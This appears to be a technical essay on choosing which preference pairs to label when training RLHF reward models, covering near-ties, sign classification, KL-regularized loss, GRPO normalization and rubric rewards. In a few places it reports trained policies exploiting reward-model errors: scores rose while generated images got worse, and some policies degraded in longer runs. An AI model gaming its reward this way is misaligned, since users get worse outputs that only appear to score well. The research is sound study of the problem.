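Zhao and Jun also aim to order every pair, but they object to choosing pairs by width alone. They recast reward learning as sign classification, in which the learner must determine whether each pair's gap is positive or negative. A method succeeds if it gets every sign right with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

For this task, the position of a confidence interval matters as well as its width. An interval from 2 to 6 has a clear sign, while one from −0.5 to 0.7 is much narrower but includes zero, so either response could be better. D-optimal and G-optimal designs would tend to spend labels on the wide interval, even though those labels can't change the sign the learner reports. Zhao and Jun would label the second pair until its interval no longer includes zero. They describe near-ties as the most ambiguous pairs and therefore the informative ones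 to query.

Their objective follows from a short argument. The estimated gap has the right sign if its error is smaller than the true gap. The error is, with high probability, at most a multiple of the confidence width. The learner therefore needs the width to be small relative to the gap for every pair, and the worst ratio decides when it can stop. The ideal allocation is

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{z}\ \frac{\sqrt{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}}{|\Delta_z|}$$

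where $\lambda$ gives each pair's share of the labels, $H(\lambda)$ is the information matrix per label and $\Delta_z$ is the pair's true gap. Without the denominator, this would be close to G-optimal design.

Suppose ten pairs share no features, and nine have a gap of 1 while one has a gap of 0.1. The best share of the labels for each pair is proportional to $1/(p(1-p)\Delta^2)$, which is about 5 for each of the nine wide pairs and 401 for the near-tie. The near-tie would therefore receive about 90% of the labels.

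The learner doesn't know the true gaps, so Zhao and Jun approximate this allocation in rounds. Each round estimates the gaps to within a set margin of error and drops the pairs whose estimated gaps exceed that margin. The next round halves the margin for the remaining pairs. Their confidence bound holds only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier labels. The method therefore finishes by collecting new labels for all the pairs from these rounds, as many for each pair as before, and fits the reward model to the new labels. This roughly doubles the number of labels needed. They prove a lower limit on the number of labels that any method with this guarantee needs. If no gap exceeds 4, the leading term in their method's label count is within a factor of about seven of that limit, apart from logarithms and fixed constants.

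They also offer a simpler greedy rule. Let $m$ be the estimated gap and $w$ the confidence width, measured from the estimate to either end of the interval. The rule asks next about the pair with the largest value of

$$w - |m|$$

which is how much the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. It is negative for a pair whose sign is already clear. The first term favours poorly known pairs, as the older designs do, and the second favours pairs that look close. The score is high only for an unresolved pair, or for one so poorly known that even a sizeable estimate could have the wrong sign.

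Zhao and Jun compare the greedy rule with a width-only rule on $d$ pairs that share no features. One pair is a near-tie with a gap of $\varepsilon$, and the others have gaps of 1. The width-only rule keeps all the intervals about equally wide, so it labels every pair almost equally often until the near-tie is settled, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The greedy rule stops labeling a pair once the sign of its gap is clear, so it needs only on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 10 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 1,000 labels for the width-only rule and 110 for the greedy rule, ignoring constants and logarithms.

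About 100 of those 110 labels go to the near-tie. The greedy rule saves labels on the nine pairs whose winners are already clear, but a developer who cares only about regret would also stop collecting labels on those. The theorem is a good argument against collecting more labels on settled pairs, but it assumes that the learner must get the near-tie's sign right, so it doesn't show that doing so is worth 100 labels.

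### Zhao and Jun's experiments

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. They used a small language model, Gemma 2, to turn each response into a list of features, kept that model frozen and trained only a linear reward on top. The methods chose pairs in batches of 50, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The greedy rule had five rivals:

- random sampling
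- uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps
- selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first whose lower confidence limit falls below a threshold
- APO
- D-optimal design

The greedy rule produced the most accurate reward models on held-out pairs. D-optimal design did well early but improved little after that, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and ended up close to the greedy rule. This fits the form of the greedy score, which combines the two.

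Zhao and Jun also tested best-of-N sampling. For each of 1,000 new prompts, another language model wrote eight responses, the trained reward model picked one, and two larger reward models scored the pick. The greedy rule's lead over each rival is reported as a percentage of that rival's gain over random picks. If random picks averaged 0, a rival's picks 2.0 and the greedy rule's picks 2.1, the improvement would be 5%. The greedy rule scored higher than all five rivals with both scoring models and at all three labelling budgets. Its lead was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design, and some confidence intervals included zero.

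The best-of-N test comes closer than accuracy to measuring what a policy achieves, because accuracy weights every held-out pair equally, however large the gap between the two responses. But the judges were reward models, not people. Each pair in the dataset also has only one label, so the experiment couldn't test the effect of collecting hundreds of labels on a near-tie. The greedy rule's advantage may come largely from unresolved pairs that turned out to have a clear winner.

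In a third experiment, Zhao and Jun tested the method that works in rounds on 100 invented pairs with known gaps. Sixty pairs were easy, with gaps between 0.61 and 1.00, and forty were hard, with gaps between about 0.045 and 0.09. A pair counted as settled when its estimated gap was larger than its estimated uncertainty. Their method settled more pairs than any of the five rival methods, after about 10,000 labels and again after 20,000, or 200 per pair.

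Uncertainty sampling, which came closest to querying only near-ties, settled far fewer pairs than every other method, including random choice. It concentrated on the hard pairs, whose feature differences were almost the same, so it learned too little about the other features to settle many of the easy pairs.

### The objection to regret

Zhao and Jun object that the regret measure Das and colleagues use considers only the prompt with the largest loss, and that existing guarantees for it describe the worst case without showing which problems are easier. They also object that the measure ignores every response except the best. If a reward model correctly ranks the best of three responses first but swaps the other two, a policy that always gives the top response has zero regret, even though the reward model is wrong about one of the three pairs. Zhao and Jun think a reward model should capture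 the relative quality of all responses, not just identify the best one.

The swap can affect what users receive when best-of-N sampling misses the best response. If the language model produces the first response 10% of the time and the other two 45% each, four samples will miss the first response and include both of the others about 57% of the time. The answer then depends on how the second and third are ranked. If their rewards differ by 2, the swap lowers reward by 1.15 per prompt on average. If they differ by 0.01, it lowers reward by 0.006. The objection is therefore a good reason to measure regret over all the candidate sets a policy might face, or over the whole distribution if the policy spreads its probability across responses, but not to count a swap between near-tied responses the same as one across a large gap.

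A developer might still prefer the stricter standard of ordering every pair correctly if she doesn't know how others will use the reward model. She can't calculate regret for a policy that doesn't exist yet, but a reward model that meets this standard will pick the best response from any set of candidates. If a policy spreads its probability across responses, the odds also depend on the size of the gaps between rewards, so the correct order alone isn't enough. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's performance affects the aligned language model, and suggest designing an objective that targets the result of RLHF directly.

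### Adding a tolerance

Sign classification needs far more labels as the smallest gap shrinks. In the example with ten pairs, reducing the near-tie's gap from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the number of labels the greedy rule needs from about 110 to about a million. An exact tie has no right sign, so labelling would never end. Zhao and Jun avoid this by assuming that every gap is larger than zero.

A tolerance $\varepsilon_0$ removes the problem. The learner must get the sign right for every pair with a gap above $\varepsilon_0$, and may give either answer for the rest. It can stop asking about a pair once the confidence interval for the gap excludes zero or lies entirely within $\varepsilon_0$ of zero. One of these happens after at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ labels. With a tolerance of 0.1, the ten pairs need about 110 labels, whether the smallest gap is 0.1, 0.001 or exactly zero. When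 the learner chooses between the two responses of a tolerated pair, its choice is at most 0.1 worse than the other response.

This is the indifference zone from Bechhofer's designs, with the same sharp cutoff. It does handle the earlier example of 100 responses, each 0.01 better than the last. If the pool contains distant pairs as well as neighbours, the learner must still order the best and worst responses correctly, because they differ by 0.99.

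The method would need little change to allow a tolerance. In their experiment with invented pairs, Zhao and Jun already replaced the estimated gap in the objective with a precision target whenever the target was larger, and multiplied the target by 0.7 each time the method met it. Stopping that reduction at $\varepsilon_0$ would provide the tolerance.

### Three scores for the four pairs

People call all of these rules "uncertainty" rules, but the rules rank pairs P1 to P4 differently. In the table, the confidence width is two standard deviations.

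| Pair | Estimate $m$ | Standard deviation $s$ | Entropy of the next label, in bits | Width $2s$ | Greedy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, known near-tie | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P2, unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| P3, leaning but very uncertain | 1 | 2 | 0.93 | 4 | 3 |
| P4, settled | 3 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1 | −2 |

The known near-tie shares first place with P2 in the ranking by entropy but comes last in the ranking by width, below P4, whose winner is hardly in doubt. The greedy rule puts P3 first, then P2, then P1, and gives P4 no labels. This nearly matches the ranking by value of information, where P2 and P3 are tied.

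The greedy order depends on how wide the intervals are. Zhao and Jun multiply the standard error by $2.4\sqrt{\log(2(2+k)/\delta)}$, where $k$ is the number of different pairs labelled so far and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error. With 1,000 pairs and a 5% chance of error, the multiplier is about 7.8 instead of 2. P4 then scores 0.9 and P1 scores 0.4, so the rule would select the settled pair for labelling before the known near-tie.

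With either width, the developer would label P2 and P3 before P1. Suppose the true gaps of P2 and P3 are both 1 and their estimates settle there. With a width of two standard deviations, fewer than 30 labels would bring both scores below 0.1. Until then, the greedy rule and the regret argument would both favor labeling these two pairs.

After that, if the true gap of P1 is 0.02, the greedy rule would require roughly 38,000 more labels on P1 to avoid a loss of 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.1, the developer would need no more labels on P1, because its whole interval already lies within 0.1 of zero.

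## The case that some near-ties decide the result

A tolerance limits the loss for a policy that picks a single response. If the policy spreads its probability over several responses, even a small error in an estimated gap can change how often users receive each one, and the change is often largest for close pairs.

### What an error in the gap costs

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective for the true rewards, given by the closed form that Calandriello and colleagues state. Rearranging that formula expresses the reward through the policy:

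$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_0(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

Now take any other policy $\hat\pi$, such as one trained on a flawed reward model, and substitute this expression for the true reward in its objective. The terms containing $\pi_0$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

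The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero for $\pi^*$, so the loss from using $\hat\pi$ is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

Suppose there are only two responses, and $\pi^*$ gives the first one probability $p$. An error of $e$ in the estimated gap multiplies the odds by $\exp(e/\beta)$. For small errors, the KL divergence is about half of $p(1-p)(e/\beta)^2$, and the loss is therefore

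$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,e^2}{2\beta}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ also appeared in the information from a label, where $p$ was the chance that an annotator prefers the first response. Here $p$ is the chance that the policy gives that response. With $\beta = 0.1$, equal starting probabilities and a gap of 0.2, annotators prefer the better response 55% of the time, while the optimal policy gives it 88% of the time. Both versions of the factor are largest at an exact tie, but the policy's version falls much faster as the gap grows.

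The next table shows the exact loss when a developer with $\beta = 0.1$ underestimates the gap by 0.2. The two responses start with equal probabilities, and the first is better except at a gap of zero.

| True gap | Optimal probability of the first response | Probability after the error | Reward lost | Loss in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 0 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.046 | 0.046 |
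| 0.2 | 88% | 50% | 0.076 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 99.995% | 99.966% | 0.0003 | 0.00004 |

At an exact tie, the error turns a 50/50 policy into an 88/12 policy. The reward doesn't change, because the two responses are equally good, and the whole loss of 0.033 is the penalty for an unnecessary move away from the starting policy. At a gap of 1, the same error costs over 800 times less. (An error of 0.2 is rather large for the approximation, which would give 0.05 at the tie. It also moves the peak for underestimates slightly, to a gap of about 0.13.)

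When the true gap is 0.5 and the developer estimates it at 0.3, she still identifies the better response. A policy that always gave that response would lose nothing from her error, but the spread-out policy loses 0.02 of reward because it gives the worse response more often than it should.

An error of 0.2 is the standard error after 100 labels on a near-tie. With $n$ labels on an exact tie, the expected loss is about $1/(2\beta n)$ once the errors are small. For $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.005 after 1,000 labels and 0.0005 after 10,000. These labels would have no value under the regret calculation for a single choice, but a developer who cares about the regularized objective gains a little from each one.

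Lowering $\beta$ makes the policy more sensitive to the gap, but the loss doesn't keep growing. With an error of 0.2 at an exact tie, $\beta = 1$ gives a 55/45 policy and a loss of 0.005. With $\beta = 0.01$, the policy puts almost all its probability on one response, but the loss is only 0.007 because the penalty for moving is so small. The loss at a tie cannot exceed $\beta \log 2$, so it goes to zero as $\beta$ falls and the policy approaches one that always picks the top-scoring response.

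Whether the 0.033 is a real loss depends on why the developer wants the penalty. If she wants it only as protection against a flawed reward model, a shift between two equally good responses may not bother her. In the earlier travel example, though, users would have been split evenly between reading about the train and the bus, and the error would lead 88% of them to read about the same one. If the two answers gave opposing views on a political question, many people would consider that a serious change, even though the average reward stayed the same.

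### Which pairs carry the weight

A tie in reward has the largest weight only when the two responses start out equally likely. Suppose one response starts at 1% and the other at 99%, again with $\beta = 0.1$. If their rewards are equal, the optimal policy stays at 1% and 99%, and $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01. If the rare response is better by 0.46, the optimal policy is evenly split, and $p(1-p)$ reaches its maximum of 0.25. For this prompt, a small error in the reward gap therefore changes the policy most when the gap is near 0.46, which is not a near-tie.

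With more than two responses, the same approximation gives a sum over pairs:

$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \pi^*(y)\,\pi^*(y')\,e(y,y')^2$$

where $e(y,y')$ is the error in the gap between $y$ and $y'$. A pair matters if the optimal policy often produces both of its responses. Consider four equally likely responses with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reward model overrates one of the two best responses by 0.2, the loss is 0.033. If it overrates one of the two worst by the same amount, the loss is about 0.00002. Both mistakes concern a perfect tie, but the policy will hardly ever produce the two worst responses, so their order is of little importance.

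### Group normalization

The formula for $\pi^*$ assumes that the developer trains on the rewards as they are. A common training method rescales them separately for each prompt. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has the policy write a group of responses to the same prompt and has a reward model score them. It then computes an advantage for each response:

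$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Subtracting the group's mean removes the need for the second large model that PPO trains to predict the average reward. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the advantages for every prompt on the same scale.

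Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes information about how large the gaps between rewards are. If one group of four responses has rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, and another has rewards of 4, 5, 5 and 6, their standard deviations are about 0.007 and 0.7. Both groups have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so the near-tied responses push the policy as strongly as those that differ by whole units. For groups of two, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that only the sign of the gap remains, so gaps of 0.001 and 5 have the same effect.

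Dividing the rewards by 0.007 also weakens the KL penalty relative to them. *DeepSeekMath* used a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.04. For the near-tied group, this is equivalent to training on the original rewards with a $\beta$ of about 0.0003, at least until the standard deviation changes.

Reward models make errors, and normalization magnifies these too. If the model's scores are typically off by 0.01, the errors make almost no difference in the group with rewards from 4 to 6. In the near-tied group they are as large as the gaps between rewards, so training will often push hard towards the wrong response. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for AI agents, derives a lower limit on the squared error of the training update under GRPO. For a given amount of noise, this limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

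In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe what they see as an example from image generation. Reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images for the same prompt, and GRPO turns the tiny differences into large advantages, which they call "illusory advantage". During training, the scores kept rising while the images got worse, with oversaturated colors under one reward model and unnaturally dark pictures under another.

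Their remedy is to compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward, which improved the overall result on their own benchmark by 5.84%. Near-ties can still do harm, however, because if the comparisons are consistent, four images receive win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, no matter how close in quality they are. Wang and colleagues argue that picking the better of two similar images is usually more reliable than scoring each one separately. If they are right, the method makes fewer mistakes on near-ties, but each mistake still has its full effect on training.

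### Dropping the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler remedy called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It still subtracts the mean but no longer divides by the standard deviation, and it also removes a separate adjustment for response length. The near-tied group then has advantages of −0.01, 0, 0 and 0.01, a hundredth of those in the other group.

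Dr. GRPO was a response to a different problem. Its designers trained models on mathematics questions, scoring each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not. The standard deviation is small when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, so GRPO gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. The effect is fairly mild with these rewards. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.5 if half the answers are correct and 0.33 if only one is, a ratio of about 1.5.

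Rewards that can take many values allow much greater distortion. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies recommendation systems where the reward for suggesting an item is the share of people who named it. If one list of suggestions contains an item that 1 of 40 people named and the other lists contain nothing anyone named, GRPO gives that list the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. Training a Llama model on these averaged rewards became unstable after about 850 steps. But a Qwen model trained normally with an added control on list length, and the paper treats the fortyfold amplification as a worst case. Learned reward models also give continuous scores, and developers still train on them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses one as the main GRPO reward for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the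 answer.

Direct tests of the division have had mixed results. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* examines a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, under which a policy should settle at a stable mixture of two answers. With groups of four, normalization moved the predicted balance point from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained model with 9 billion parameters settled at 0.695. On a set of survey questions, though, normalization made little difference. *GDPO* (2026) reports that dropping the division did harm when training small language models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. The share of outputs with the correct format was 76% with standard GRPO and zero without the division.

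A developer with several rewards may therefore want some form of rescaling. But for near-ties, she can't tell from the standard deviation of a group whether the responses are really close or the reward model has merely failed to separate them. Enlarging the gaps is useful if the model has failed to separate the responses but still orders them correctly. If the responses are really close, the policy learns a strong preference that brings almost no reward.

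### Small gaps and slow training

Without the division, near-tied responses have little effect on the policy, which protects it from noise but can also make training very slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this through the reward variance, meaning the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that the policy is likely to produce. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount grows at least in proportion to

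$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit on the training time is ten times higher. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the learned one, and it doesn't depend on how accurately the reward model ranks the responses.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They treated an existing high-quality reward model as the true reward, and made one "perfectly accurate" model by squeezing its scores closer together without changing their order. They trained with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows, RLOO's advantages equal those of Dr. GRPO times a constant, so RLOO doesn't enlarge small gaps.

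The perfectly accurate model ranked every pair correctly, but its reward variance was only 0.11. The most accurate of the ordinary reward models ranked 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly and had a variance of 0.63. With the same training budget, the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly less than the less accurate models did. Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with that gain, which is negative partly because the perfectly accurate model was included. The average of variance and overall accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

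This is strong evidence against judging a reward model only by how many pairs it orders correctly, the standard that Zhao and Jun apply to near-ties. But it isn't evidence for measuring true near-ties more precisely, because the squeezed model slowed the policy's learning by making large gaps look small. In longer runs, policies trained on the less accurate models also stopped improving sooner, and some got worse as they exploited the models' errors. Razin and colleagues add that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

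In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) examine which individual errors slow the policy down. In one of their examples, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose the policy starts with 1% of its probability on the best response, 10% on the mediocre one and 89% on the rest, which makes the average reward −0.8. In their simplest setting, training pushes each response in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The push is $0.1 \times 1.6 = 0.16$ for the mediocre response and $0.01 \times 1.8 = 0.018$ for the best.

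The mediocre response therefore grows about nine times as fast at first. As it takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8, which leaves the best response a lead of only 0.2. The best response grows in proportion to that lead multiplied by its own very small probability, so the policy can stay near the mediocre response for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. The true gap of 0.2 determines where the policy should end up, but in this case grossly exaggerating the gap gets the policy there sooner than using the exact value.

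Shang and colleagues also identify errors that do hardly any damage. A wrong score for a response usually doesn't matter if it lies below the policy's average reward, because training makes the response less likely anyway. It also matters little if the policy almost never produces the response. They used the first result to build a "harm-aware" measure of accuracy, which ignores a misordered pair when the response that people rejected scores below the average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

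In the same tests, weighting each comparison by how likely the policy was to produce its responses didn't consistently help. This casts some doubt on the pair weights in the loss formula above, which rest on a similar idea. The evidence is indirect, though, because Shang and colleagues used length-adjusted probabilities from the starting policy, while the formula uses the optimal policy and also accounts for the size of each error.

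### Accuracy among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a trained policy depends mainly on whether the reward model can tell excellent responses from merely great ones. They start from the same regularized objective and put the true rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, with the starting policy's responses spread evenly along it. A reward of 0.95 then means that a response is better than 95% of what the starting policy produces. The reward model may scramble the order, but its scores have the same even spread. The expected true reward of the trained policy is

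$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $t(u)$ is the true reward of the responses that the reward model scores at $u$. The exponential gives high-scoring responses far more weight than the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of the scores has 63% of the weight and the bottom half has 0.7%.

If the reward model orders everything correctly except the top tenth, which it reverses, the expected reward falls from 0.900 to 0.890. Reversing the bottom tenth instead lowers it by about a millionth. With $\beta = 0.01$, the policy relies more heavily on the very highest scores, and reversing the top tenth lowers the reward from 0.99 to 0.91. This agrees with the curves that Zhang and colleagues computed. A reward model with errors at the top can seem adequate while the policy stays near its starting point, but the results get worse as the policy moves further away.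 A model that ranks only the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible result once the policy has moved a moderate distance.

The loss from scrambling the top tenth can't exceed 0.1, because no response there is more than 0.1 better than another. But this scale measures rank, not the size of the difference in quality. The responses at the 91st and 99th percentiles might be almost equally good, or one might contain a dangerous mistake. The theory therefore shows that accuracy at the top matters most, but doesn't establish that near-ties at the top matter most.

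Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share it meets. Another model, GPT-4.1, wrote a first rubric for each prompt, then compared pairs of responses and added criteria that distinguished them. The responses in "good" pairs came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and those in "great" pairs came from a stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the last version, the great responses came from a more diverse set of models.

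The researchers measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which response in a pair was better, separately for pairs from a stronger policy and pairs from a weaker one. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on the rubric rewards and recorded how often it beat a stronger version of the same model.

| Rubric | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
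|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The most informative comparison is between two equally refined rubrics, one from a good pair and one from a great pair. The rubric from the great pair was more accurate on high-reward responses and slightly less accurate on low-reward ones, and it produced the better policy in all three areas. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics soon peaked, then got worse, while those trained on the most diverse rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

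Accuracy on high-reward pairs doesn't fully explain the win rates. The diverse rubrics were less accurate on those pairs than the rubrics from four great pairs, yet led to higher win rates. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates could partly reflect its own preferences. However, the health and finance policies also improved on separate benchmarks with criteria from experts. On the health benchmark, the score rose from 0.300 with the first rubrics to 0.351 with the diverse ones.

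The accuracy figures count ties as errors, so a rubric can score below 50%. A short list of yes-or-no criteria often gives two strong responses the same total, and much of the improvement may have come from breaking these ties. Zhang and colleagues describe a medical prompt about a patient with serious symptoms, where two great responses initially scored the same. A new criterion required mentioning that the patient needs urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response did.

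A missing instruction to get an urgent scan is probably a large difference in quality. The two medical responses are therefore more like the invented pair P2, which is unresolved, than P1, which is a known near-tie. The rubric didn't capture the difference, but one well-chosen criterion revealed it. Hundreds more labels on two equally good responses would have had no such effect. The experiment gives good reason to examine apparent ties among the best responses, but only weak reason to measure confirmed near-ties precisely.

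### The gap between the top two

Best-of-N sampling offers a reply to the argument about top responses. As the language model generates more candidates, the best two get closer together, so confusing them loses less. If the rewards of the candidates follow a normal distribution, the averages in standard deviations are:

| Number of candidates $N$ | Best response | Second-best response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
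| 2 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.15 | 0.36 |

With 100 candidates, a developer whose reward model always put the second-best response first would still get 86% of the possible improvement over a random response. The loss from this mistake is two thirds smaller than with two candidates, but preventing it takes more labels. If one standard deviation equals a gap of 1, ordering the top two with 95% confidence takes about 10 labels at the average gap for $N = 2$ and over 80 at the average gap for $N = 100$.

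The gap shrinks slowly, though, and the result assumes that rewards are normally distributed. Under an exponential distribution, exceptional responses are more common and the expected gap between the top two is one standard deviation at every $N$. A research problem that one candidate in a thousand solves is a more extreme case, since the best response may be far ahead of the second. On the even scale that Zhang and colleagues use, by contrast, the expected gap is $1/(N+1)$, or about 0.01 with 100 candidates. A developer would need to know something about the distribution of rewards at the top before deciding to ignore the order of the best responses.

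### Repeated rounds of training

Small gains might still matter if they add up over many rounds. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative form of GRPO in which each round starts from the previous round's policy. The KL penalty then applies to the distance from this newer policy, and the developer continues training the reward model on new responses mixed with 10% of the earlier data.

If the rewards stay the same and each round reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds multiply the odds between two responses by $\exp(k\Delta/\beta)$, the same as a single round with $\beta/k$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 0.01, one round moves a 50/50 policy only to 52.5/47.5, but after 50 rounds the policy gives the better response 99.3% of the time, so the near-tie has decided what it does. But the total gain in reward stays below 0.005 however many rounds are run, because a policy that starts from an even split can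 gain at most half the gap.

Gains can accumulate if each round produces new and better responses. Suppose that in each round the policy writes ten candidates, the reward model picks one, and training moves the policy's average reward to the level of that pick without changing the spread. Always picking the best gains 1.54 standard deviations per round, while tossing a coin between the top two gains 1.27. After five rounds the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is substantial. But tossing a coin still achieves 83% of the progress, and about one more round would make up the difference. Whether more precise labels are worth paying for depends on how their price compares with the price of another round. In practice the spread would probably narrow during training, so later rounds would gain less with either method.

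Errors in the same direction are more worrying than random ones. Suppose the reward model overrates the longer of two equally good answers by 0.02 in every round. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first round raises the policy's probability of giving the longer answer from 50% to 55%, which few people would notice. After 20 rounds the probability is 98%, and the developer would see no loss of reward on that pair. Independent errors of the same typical size would partly cancel, and after 20 rounds the policy would typically give one of the answers about 71% of the time.

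## What a near-tie label teaches about other comparisons and later policies

A label on two near-tied responses can be useful even if it doesn't matter which is better. The reward model scores every response with the same weights, so each label also changes the estimated reward gaps between other pairs of responses, and some of those gaps may be large.

### Trade-off ties and near-duplicates

Suppose a reward model scores responses on two features, thoroughness and brevity, and people actually give each a weight of 1. In one pair, the first response is one unit more thorough and one unit less brief than the second, a feature difference of (1, −1). In another pair, the responses have almost the same wording and differ by (0.05, −0.05). Both pairs are exact ties because the gain in thoroughness cancels the loss in brevity. The first pair is a trade-off tie, since its responses are quite different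 but equally good, and the second is a near-duplicate.

The labels on both pairs depend on the same unknown number $\delta$, the weight of thoroughness minus the weight of brevity. The gap is $\delta$ for the trade-off tie and $0.05\,\delta$ for the near-duplicate. A label on an exact tie has a Fisher information of 0.25 about the pair's own gap, so its information about $\delta$ is 0.25 for the trade-off tie but only $0.25 \times 0.05^2 = 0.000625$ for the near-duplicate. One label on the trade-off tie therefore gives 400 times as much information about how much brevity people would give up for one more unit of thoroughness.

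A policy later has to choose between two responses that differ by (2, −1.5). The true gap is 0.5, and the first response is better as long as thoroughness has more than 0.75 times the weight of brevity. If the developer already knows that the two weights add up to 2, she can write this gap as $0.5 + 1.75\,\delta$. She would choose wrongly if she underestimated $\delta$ by more than about 0.29. The number of labels she needs to choose correctly with 95% confidence depends on which pair she labels:

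| Pair she labels | Feature difference | True gap | Information per label about $\delta$ | Labels needed for the later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off tie | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.25 | about 133 |
| Near-duplicate | (0.05, −0.05) | 0 | 0.000625 | about 53,000 |
| The later pair itself | (2, −1.5) | 0.5 | 0.72 | about 46 |

The later pair is the best one to label if she knows it will come up. She learns more about the exchange rate from its labels than from labels on the tie, because its two options differ more in their features. For a fixed feature difference, a tie gives the most informative labels, but in this example the size of the difference matters much more than how close the pair is to a tie.

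A developer can learn the exchange rate from a trade-off tie without knowing how noisy the annotators are. If they split evenly on the (1, −1) pair, the two weights must be equal. A 62–38 split on the later pair gives the exchange rate only if she also knows the scale of the noise. But she has to be sure the tie is real. In Xing's model, hurried annotators split almost evenly between a fluent answer with a hidden falsehood and a clumsy but correct one. A developer who mistook this split for a real tie would conclude that fluency can make up for falsehoods, and the shared weights would carry the mistake over to every similar pair.

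### What to do with each kind of tie

A developer who wants low regret can ignore the near-duplicate, because choosing the wrong response loses nothing and she would learn almost nothing from the labels. For the trade-off tie, she should add up the regret on all the choices that the exchange rate affects. If her estimate of $\delta$ is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, her expected regret on the later choice is 0.48. A hundred labels on the trade-off tie would reduce it to about 0.01, while a hundred on the near-duplicate would leave it at 0.46. She can stop collecting labels once her estimate of the exchange rate is precise enough for the choices she expects to face.

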